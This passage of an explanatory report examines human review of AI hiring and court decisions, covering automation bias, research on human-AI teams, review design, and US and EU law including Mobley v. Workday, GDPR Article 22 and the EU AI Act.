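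People can also distrust a good system too much. In experiments published in the mid-2010s, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a formula make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. They called this algorithm aversion. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its results, even slightly.

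Automation bias and algorithm aversion can affect the same recruiter. She may accept hundreds of subtly biased rankings because each looks reasonable, then stop trusting the software after one absurd mistake, such as reading "store" as a data-storage skill. In both cases she is reacting to how obvious the errors are, which is a poor guide to how common they are. Letting her make small adjustments might restore her trust, but an employer should check how those adjustments affect accuracy, since planners' small changes to sales forecasts often made the forecasts worse.

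### When a person and an AI together do worse than one alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. An employer that compares its recruiters only with and without AI would see the improvement but wouldn't find out whether the AI does better alone.

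The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this, with equally accurate AI in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
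| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they had no sound basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT, but newer studies of generative AI show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the studies tested the AI alone. The results also vary widely and cover tasks far from hiring, so they can't replace an employer's own test.

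In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Most employers arrange human review the same way. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task. For example, a recruiter could check whether the software had read the résumé correctly, phone the applicant about a gap in it, and enter what she learned for the model to use. The 2026 finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of work, too few to show a reliable gain.

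Explanations are a less certain remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but this doesn't show that they help reviewers notice when the AI is wrong.

### What applicants think of human review

An employer may want human review even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because applicants prefer it. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Participants rated algorithmic decisions lower on fairness and trust, and found employers that used them less attractive. The size of these effects depended partly on how much of the decision the algorithm made.

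Lingjun Zhou, Jinsong Li and Jie Cao tested human review as a remedy in two studies published in 2026. According to Zhao and Wei, applicants reacted better to the organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. Zhao and Wei point out that this doesn't show the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer.

Other experiments give less support for human involvement. University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes one with nearly 250 people who had applied for a role in an online exercise. Their fairness ratings didn't seem to depend on whether an algorithm, a manager or a manager using an algorithm had decided. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) reports that people rejected by a human brooded and blamed themselves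 more than people rejected by an algorithm. Perhaps an algorithm's judgement is easier to dismiss.

Whether applicants feel fairly treated can have nothing to do with whether the decisions are right. Suppose a manager confirms 200 AI rejections in ten minutes. The applicants may feel better when they hear that a manager reviewed their cases, although she changed nothing. A careful reviewer might reverse the rejections of ten good applicants and leave the other 190 as disappointed as before. An employer can't learn from applicant surveys which kind of review it has. The rejection letter should also describe what the reviewer did, since otherwise the employer gains goodwill by misleading people.

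### Designing the review

Little research has tested how to design such a review in hiring. Zhao and Wei propose a procedure in which reviewers see the evidence, can stop the process and record why they override, but they say it has not been validated. Some of the measures below have more support than others, and an employer should treat them as a trial.

**Recording the reviewer's view first** lets the employer see how often the AI changes her mind, and whether the changes are for the better. As with interview transcripts, the reviewer writes down her own result before she sees the AI's, at least for a random tenth of the applications. The support for this is indirect. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues treated candidates equally when they chose without AI, so a record of their own first choices would have shown the AI's influence. But the experiment doesn't show that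 writing down a view helps people resist bad advice.

**Reviewers need enough time.** If a proper review takes four minutes, 200 rejections need more than 13 hours. A recruiter with two hours can spend 36 seconds on each or review 30 properly. The employer would learn more about the AI's errors from a proper review of 30 chosen at random, but the other 170 applicants would get no review, and the employer shouldn't claim they did. The case for more time rests on common sense and theory, such as Aghion and Tirole's model. How much time is enough is an open question.

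**Reviewers can be asked why they override the AI.** A reviewer notes whether she has a new fact, the AI misread something, or she weighs the evidence differently. The employer can later compare how the three kinds of override turned out. It might find that new facts usually justify an override and that weighing the evidence differently usually doesn't. Recording a reason must take only seconds, or reviewers will approve the AI's results to avoid the paperwork. Asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals too would even out the burden. There is no good evidence that giving reasons improves decisions, and Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits even though they had to give reasons.

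**Employers can plant known errors** by giving reviewers invented applications with deliberately wrong results, such as a rejection for lacking a work permit that the application clearly mentions. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent, so the employer needs results from several months. Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than real ones. To test for bias, the employer would have to plant a series of slanted shortlists, as Wilson and colleagues did. Their experiment shows that such a test can expose automation bias, but not that regular testing reduces it.

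**An audit should sample the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI.** A log of overrides leaves out every error that the reviewer missed. In the example with 1,000 applications, the reviewer accepted 900 results, of which 60 were wrong. A random sample of 100 of those 900 would contain about seven errors. A second person should judge the sample without seeing either the AI's result or the first reviewer's. This measure doesn't depend on a psychological theory, because random sampling works whatever the reasons for the errors, provided the second person can recognise them.

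**Tracking results by reviewer** has the strongest evidence behind it. Managers in the study by Hoffman and colleagues differed in how often they overruled the test and in how long their hires stayed, and a small minority of judges did better than a bail tool when they overrode it. The employer needs many cases before it judges any reviewer. If one recruiter is right in 8 of 20 overrides and another in 12 of 20, the gap could easily be luck, but a gap between 80 and 120 out of 200 would be hard to explain by luck. The employer also has to compare recruiters who handle similar applicants, and remember that it sees how people turned out only if it hired them.

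EU Policy Lab recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. That may help, but in one experiment people kept following poor advice over several rounds, which is a reason not to count on it. An employer can also use this data to decide who may override the AI, in which kinds of case and how often.

To find out whether the new procedure is worth the effort, the employer can randomly assign applications to it or to ordinary review, with the same total reviewer hours for each. Zhao and Wei suggest a similar comparison that would measure decision quality, delays, appeals and differences between groups. Where the law allows it, a third set of applications with no human review would show whether either kind of review improves on the AI alone.

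## Legal limits and who is liable

An employer that delegates a decision to AI usually remains legally responsible for it, and the company that made the software may be liable too. The law may also require the employer to test the software, warn people or keep records. Most cases so far rest on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws. Newer laws deal with AI directly, but legislators have postponed or rewritten several.

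### Treating groups alike

American law prohibits two kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a manager rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or tool seems neutral but disadvantages a legally protected group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), about a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection to the jobs. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. Disparate impact is the usual basis for claims about software, because employers seldom intend, or even know, how a model treats each group.

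A disparate impact case has up to three steps. First, the applicants identify a practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs equally well with less disparity. In the study by Li and colleagues, for example, the exploring model chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the conventional one. Rejected applicants might offer the exploring model as an alternative, and the employer might reply that its hiring rate was 27 percent, compared with 32 percent for the conventional model. Age cases are easier to defend, since the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

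The four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, is a rough test for disparity. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treats a result below 80 percent as evidence of a problem. If an employer uses three screening stages and women pass each at 90 percent of men's rate, women's overall selection rate is about 73 percent of men's, which is below the threshold even though each stage alone is above it.

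| Stage | Men left | Women left | Women's pass rate relative to men's, this stage | Same, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | – |
| Résumé screen | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% | 90% |
| AI interview | 2,500 | 2,025 | 90% | 81% |
| Offer | 1,250 | 911 | 90% | 73% |

The whole process fails the rule even though every stage satisfies it. Three vendors could each truthfully report a ratio of 90 percent, so the employer needs its own counts from application to offer. Good overall figures are not a defense for a bad stage either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a promotion test even though their employer had promoted enough other Black candidates to offset the test's effect.

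The rule is unreliable for small numbers. If 5 of 100 men and 3 of 100 women get an interview, the women's rate is only 60 percent of the men's, but chance could easily explain the gap.

Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to close a real gap between groups. An employer that finds such a gap can remove a variable, change what the model predicts or choose another model, as long as the same rules apply to everyone.

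Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed them to give such cases low priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But they have lost the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records, and they usually have no evidence of their own beyond a rejection email.

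### Auditing the tool in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring and promotion tools. The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as under the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 60 percent and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

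Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters merely consider the score can lawfully publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

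In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to Mills, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among companies where the city had found one. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used a tool unlawfully for a year could therefore be fined about $546,500.

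A published audit can also hide bias. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research in which a tool could pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants. Pooling results across employers can cause this kind of error. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and the reverse at another. An audit that combines the two would show equal selection rates, 90 of 200 for each sex. An employer should therefore ask for figures on its own jobs.

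### When the vendor's software rejects someone

The main American case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

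Workday replied that the discrimination laws don't cover software vendors. The laws cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him revise it, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the argument that Workday could be an agent. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is a traditional function of an employer, so a company that takes over that function becomes the employer's agent, whether it uses people or software (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

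Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing. She also asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because it wouldn't know, and nobody else would be either unless the vendor counted as an agent.

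Mobley lost on three points. Workday was not an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. He had given no facts to suggest that it meant to discriminate, since knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. He had also accused Workday of helping its customers to discriminate, which California law forbids, but hadn't said which customers did so or how Workday knew. Lin let him revise that last claim, and the disparate impact claims went ahead.

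In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, called a collective. The test at that stage is lenient. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley met it by alleging a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 had joined by October 2026. The potential group is far larger. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software, though this figure doesn't show how many of them an AI feature had scored.

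Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under this law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers were liable for theirs, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

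### What the Workday case has not decided

All these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated, that Workday acted as its customers' agent, or that anyone was denied a job because of a score. The agent theory comes from a single trial court, whose rulings don't bind other courts.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Their statistics include a disparity of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. These figures make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the gaps are. If a screen passed 10 percent of a million white applicants and 9.24 percent of a million Black applicants, the gap would be about 18 standard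 deviations. Black applicants would still pass at 92 percent of the white rate, well above four-fifths.

The plaintiffs also point to rejections at night and at weekends. The timing suggests automation but not necessarily AI, because an employer's own knock-out question can also reject someone at 2 a.m.

Workday answered on November 10, 2026. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says each customer switches on and configures the tools and then decides whom to reject, so the court would have to examine each job separately. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes,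 rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

That last comparison is weak evidence, since most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants at the two sets of employers would be more useful. The argument that customers decide also needs evidence about what recruiters do. The score is advice if recruiters regularly open and advance low-scoring applications, but if they hardly ever do, the customers have kept only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. The software's logs could show which is true at each employer.

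Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people can afford a lawsuit over a job they didn't get.

Mills reports that the plaintiffs in another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, sued in California in January 2026, accusing the vendor of building profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. They rely on consumer-reporting law. If it applies, applicants could gain rights to see and dispute the information, as they already can with a background check, and wouldn't have to prove discrimination.

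In Connecticut, since October 1, 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing but doesn't have to. Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to negotiate audit rights and indemnities with vendors. An indemnity can shift the cost of a lawsuit to the vendor, but the employer is still liable to the applicant. Audit rights are probably worth more, because they let the employer find problems before anyone sues.

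### Decisions that software makes alone

European data protection law limits automated decisions whether or not they discriminate against anyone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is rejecting a job application online without human involvement.

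There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, since an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. Large employers have a better case for necessity. Guidance from European regulators gives the example of a company that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may be unable to find suitable candidates without an automatic first sift. A retailer with 200 applications would struggle to make that argument. Even when the employer can rely on consent or contractual necessity, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

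Companies used to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling made this harder by treating a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a candidate score could be an automated decision if recruiters reject nearly everyone below a certain number. In hiring, the duties may fall mainly on the employer, because a vendor often processes data only on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA ran its own scoring business. The Amsterdam court in the Uber case reached a similar result by looking at the quality of the human step, and called Uber's review of dismissed drivers little more than symbolic.

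People can also ask how an automated decision came about. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian woman's case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, after a phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract. The court said the agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

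Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would give employers more freedom to automate, and it would weaken the argument that a retailer with 200 applications could have had staff read them. The omnibus regulation on AI that became law in July 2026 does not amend the GDPR, so the current wording applies unless legislators adopt the Commission's proposal.

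### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses are legal but carry the heaviest duties.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | High-risk |
| Deciding on terms of work, promotion or dismissal; assigning tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring performance | High-risk |
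| Helping a court research facts and law, or apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| Helping police assess evidence or the risk that someone will offend | High-risk |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned since February 2025 |
| Forecasting demand for goods, scheduling hearings | Generally outside the high-risk rules |

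Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a hiring tool can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it materially influences decisions, even when a human makes the final one. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. An employer can therefore avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through genuine human review and still have to comply with the AI Act.

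A system in a high-risk area is exempt if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns or prepares for an assessment. A system that only converts résumés to a common format might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out most software that ranks candidates. A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

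Most duties fall on the provider, which is usually the vendor. It must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, document the system, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and test its accuracy. The employer must follow the instructions, appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system, and tell applicants that it is using one. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

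An employer that uses a general chatbot not sold for hiring to rank applicants changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one. It may then unintentionally become a provider, with a provider's duties. Managers who ask ChatGPT whom to promote could create this problem without the employer's knowledge.

These duties don't apply to employment and court uses until December 2, 2027. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the digital omnibus delayed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons. Systems on the market by the new date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A retailer could buy a screening tool in November 2027 and use it for years outside the high-risk rules, as long as its design stayed the same.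 The bans and Article 22 apply regardless of these dates.

The omnibus also lets employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to detect and correct bias. The GDPR normally protects this data strictly, but employers need it to compare how a model treats different groups. The processing must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, and the new rules don't require employers to test for bias.

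### What courts must do

A European court that uses AI to research or apply the law will have duties similar to an employer's, and as a public body it must also assess the effects on people's rights before using the system. Cooley describes August 2, 2030 as the final deadline for all systems for public authorities, but in the original act that date applied only to systems already on the market. A court buying a new system would therefore be wise to plan for the earlier date.

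Elsewhere the limits come mostly from case law. Colombia's T-323 ruling forbids replacing a judge's reasoning with AI, and *Loomis* restricts how Wisconsin judges may use a risk score. The proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence has not become law.

In the United States, people harmed by a court's reliance on bad software have little chance of compensation. Judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so the usual remedy is an appeal, which can in principle correct a wrongful detention but can't help the victim of a wrongful release. Suing the developer may not work either. Christian Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool, after a man released by a New Jersey court allegedly killed her son. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the tool was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

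### Notices, records and appeals in American states

The United States has no federal law on AI in hiring, so an employer's duties depend on the state. In California, civil rights regulations apply discrimination law to automated systems, and privacy regulations give people rights over automated decisions by larger businesses.

| Duty | California | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory use | Since October 1, 2025 | Since January 1, 2026, including use of ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group | Through existing discrimination law |
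| Notice | Before use, from January 1, 2027 | Since January 1, 2026 | Before use, and an explanation after an unfavourable decision, from January 1, 2027 |
| Records | Four years, since October 1, 2025 | No new duty in the act | At least three years, from January 1, 2027 |
| Appeal | Opt-out or appeal to a person, with exceptions, from January 1, 2027 | None in the act | Correction of wrong data and human review, from January 1, 2027 |

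Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required employers and vendors to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the act and, in May 2026, before it had taken effect, replaced it with a narrower law. Many summaries still describe the old act's duties and dates.

California's privacy rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, an employer needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers it along with other information and has the authority to change the result. This is close to the test for a substantive review, and it gives employers a reason to record what their reviewers do. The right to opt out also has a wide exception for hiring tools that only assess how well people would do the job, work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. Employers therefore need a validation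 study even where they don't need an appeal procedure.

Illinois has the simplest law and perhaps the strictest, because it bans discriminatory effects as well as intent and gives no exemption for testing. But an applicant who learns from a notice that an employer used AI still doesn't know whether the AI discriminated. The records California requires employers to keep are more useful for finding that out, because a lawyer can obtain them years later and calculate the selection ratios.

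### Pay that an algorithm sets

Pay has attracted less legislation than hiring. California's privacy rules cover decisions on pay, including pay for each task, so a business that sets pay automatically will have to give workers notice and information about how the tool works. The opt-out has an exception for pay decisions as well.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for ride-hailing and delivery. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems affect their pay and what factors those systems use. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

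These rules don't apply in Britain, where Binns and colleagues studied dynamic pricing and where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam dismissal case worked. They also don't ban offering two drivers different pay for the same trip. A driver could learn that past behaviour affects the offers and still have no right to the higher rate, unless the difference was discriminatory or broke a minimum-wage law.

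## Whether some decisions should stay with people

Laws like Article 22 exist partly because of the fear that software will get decisions wrong. Even if an AI is at least as accurate as the person it would replace, there may be reasons to keep a person making the decision. Those reasons concern what an employer or a court owes the people it decides about, so accuracy tests can't settle how much they count.

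### The right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one person took the trouble to look into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) takes Taylor's case seriously but rejects the right to a human decision that it seems to support.

Huq's reason is that a review that helps Taylor also affects everyone else. Reviewers reverse correct results as well as wrong ones, and the people who ask for a review may be the ones with the most money or education, not the strongest cases. If the tool is missing a fact that matters, adding it helps everybody, while correcting cases one by one does not fix the tool.

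Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The tool would have to produce accurate probabilities and respect due process, privacy and equality. The argument covers only government decisions, and Huq would keep machines away from those that depend on moral judgment. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and thinks people may one day demand machine decisions as a right.

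Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people's bad decisions don't show that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want individuals to be able to challenge AI decisions, in addition to having rules for whole systems. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes, as Huq does, that the right has failed, but still wants people involved before, after and above the automated step.

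A right to contest decisions and a duty to correct the tool can support each other. Fixing the tool a year later would not have helped Taylor get housing, and without complaints like hers, the tool's errors may go unnoticed.

### Arguments for delegating

People whose cases are alike should get the same result, but human deciders often treat them differently. Tasioulas (2024) sets out this argument in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* before criticising it. The argument draws on work by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on "noise", or unwanted variation in judgments. For example, a judge may be harsher after a favourite football team loses, and two judges who are equally harsh overall may disagree about which cases deserve harsh treatment.

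A fixed formula avoids this noise, but an LLM may not. Harvard Law School describes research in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in over 800,000 queries. The answers changed over time, and an irrelevant remark about the best colour could affect them. Chen argued that a person would probably be more consistent, but a fair comparison would give judges the same test. A court could use one fixed version of a model and ask it each question several times.

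Delay is another reason to delegate, because a claim that takes years to enforce is worth less to the person who wins it. The Crown Courts of England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases, according to the British politician Robert Buckland. Governments could hire more judges, or give existing ones tools such as JudgeGPT, but Tasioulas notes that it is hard to win votes for spending on courts.

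Using software to decide cases could speed up courts, but they would treat people less equally if those with money kept human judges and others got software. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' access to human attention while everyone else gets automated systems. A court can limit this inequality by using the same procedure for every claim of a given kind.

Human deciders are opaque, as critics often say AI is. But an auditor can run the same case through software thousands of times, changing only the defendant's name, which nobody can do with a judge. This advantage disappears if the vendor refuses access, so the buyer has to secure access in the contract.

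The last argument is that an employer with 50 biased managers has to change 50 people, but one with a biased model can measure and correct the bias in one place. *JustEva* (2025) offers a toolkit for measuring the fairness of LLMs on legal tasks, and its tests found significant problems. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* objects that LLMs trained on past judgments inherit, and sometimes amplify, the biases in those judgments. Measuring a bias doesn't remove it, but a court can refuse to use the model until it improves.

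Central control also gives great power to whoever has it. I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law* warns of a "rule of coders", in which a few developers gain influence over decisions that trained civil servants used to make.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

An employer or court that decides against someone owes that person the reasons that produced the decision. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Posner said it isn't clear that the reasons an AI gives are the ones that produced its decision. But he also spoke of a gap between how judges justify their rulings and how they reach them. Huq adds that officials make many decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons.

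The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks AI should be assessed only on its output, and could replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did. Tasioulas replies that explanation, answerability and reciprocity also matter, but doesn't conclude that AI can never properly replace a judge.

The demand for true reasons is a stronger objection to some kinds of software than to others. If a formula adds up points, an auditor can trace exactly how it reached its result, while few judges can show exactly how they reached theirs. With an LLM, an auditor can at least test the stated reason. If that reason is that the applicant lacked retail experience, the auditor can add three years of it to the résumé and run the model again several times. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason was probably wrong.

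A human signature on an AI-drafted ruling doesn't make the reasons in it any truer. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. It is much easier for the human referee to agree with a draft, which only takes a signature, than to disagree, which means revising the draft and having the agency investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is also too short to read most hearing transcripts, so claimants would often get reasons that the referee had approved but not worked out.

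People also want somebody to answer for a decision by explaining it, accepting blame and perhaps facing a penalty. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict what the machines will do, their users don't fully control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame when one causes harm.

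The gap in responsibility for an AI tool's mistakes is narrower than it looks. An employer can't predict each mistake, but it can measure how often the tool makes them, and it chose to use the tool anyway. Leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee a penalty for mistakes either. American judges, for example, generally can't be sued for damages over their rulings.

However, an insurer can compensate a wrongly dismissed worker without anyone admitting a mistake or answering for the decision. The employer can do better by naming in advance a manager who answers for the system and has the power to stop it. Even then, the worker has no one who decided their particular case and can explain why.

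### Hearings, exceptions and repeated mistakes

Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, and prescribes without listening or explaining. The other treats free people, learns from them and does nothing without their consent. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes a similar idea from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view to present. On this account, a hearing has value even if it doesn't change the result.

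Coglianese quotes Huq's reply that an official who hurriedly ranks people and airs their flaws may offend their dignity more than a machine would. An LLM can also let people speak and can respond to what they say.

Few people would value a hearing before a judge who couldn't change the result. Much of a hearing's value therefore comes from the chance to persuade, which software can offer if its decisions respond to good arguments. The remaining objection is that only another person can recognise someone as an equal. Experiments can't prove or refute this, but the objection seems strongest when the decision expresses blame.

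Another argument is that no rule fits every case, so somebody has to be able to make exceptions. Exceptions are also one way the law changes, and software trained on past rulings could hold it in place. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) examines this risk. Posner and Saran's experiments add to the worry, because the AI followed precedent almost regardless of sympathy for the parties.

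Exceptions can also be unfair. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. According to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps also grew. A court could let software decide ordinary cases and refer unusual ones to a judge. But software may not detect what makes a case unusual, so the parties also need a way to ask for a judge.

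The last argument for leaving some decisions to people is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose human judges and an AI each get 500 of 10,000 benefit claims wrong. The judges' mistakes fall on many kinds of people, while the AI's might all fall on the 500 claimants with two part-time jobs, who then have no chance of a correct decision. Hiring software creates the same problem when many employers use it.

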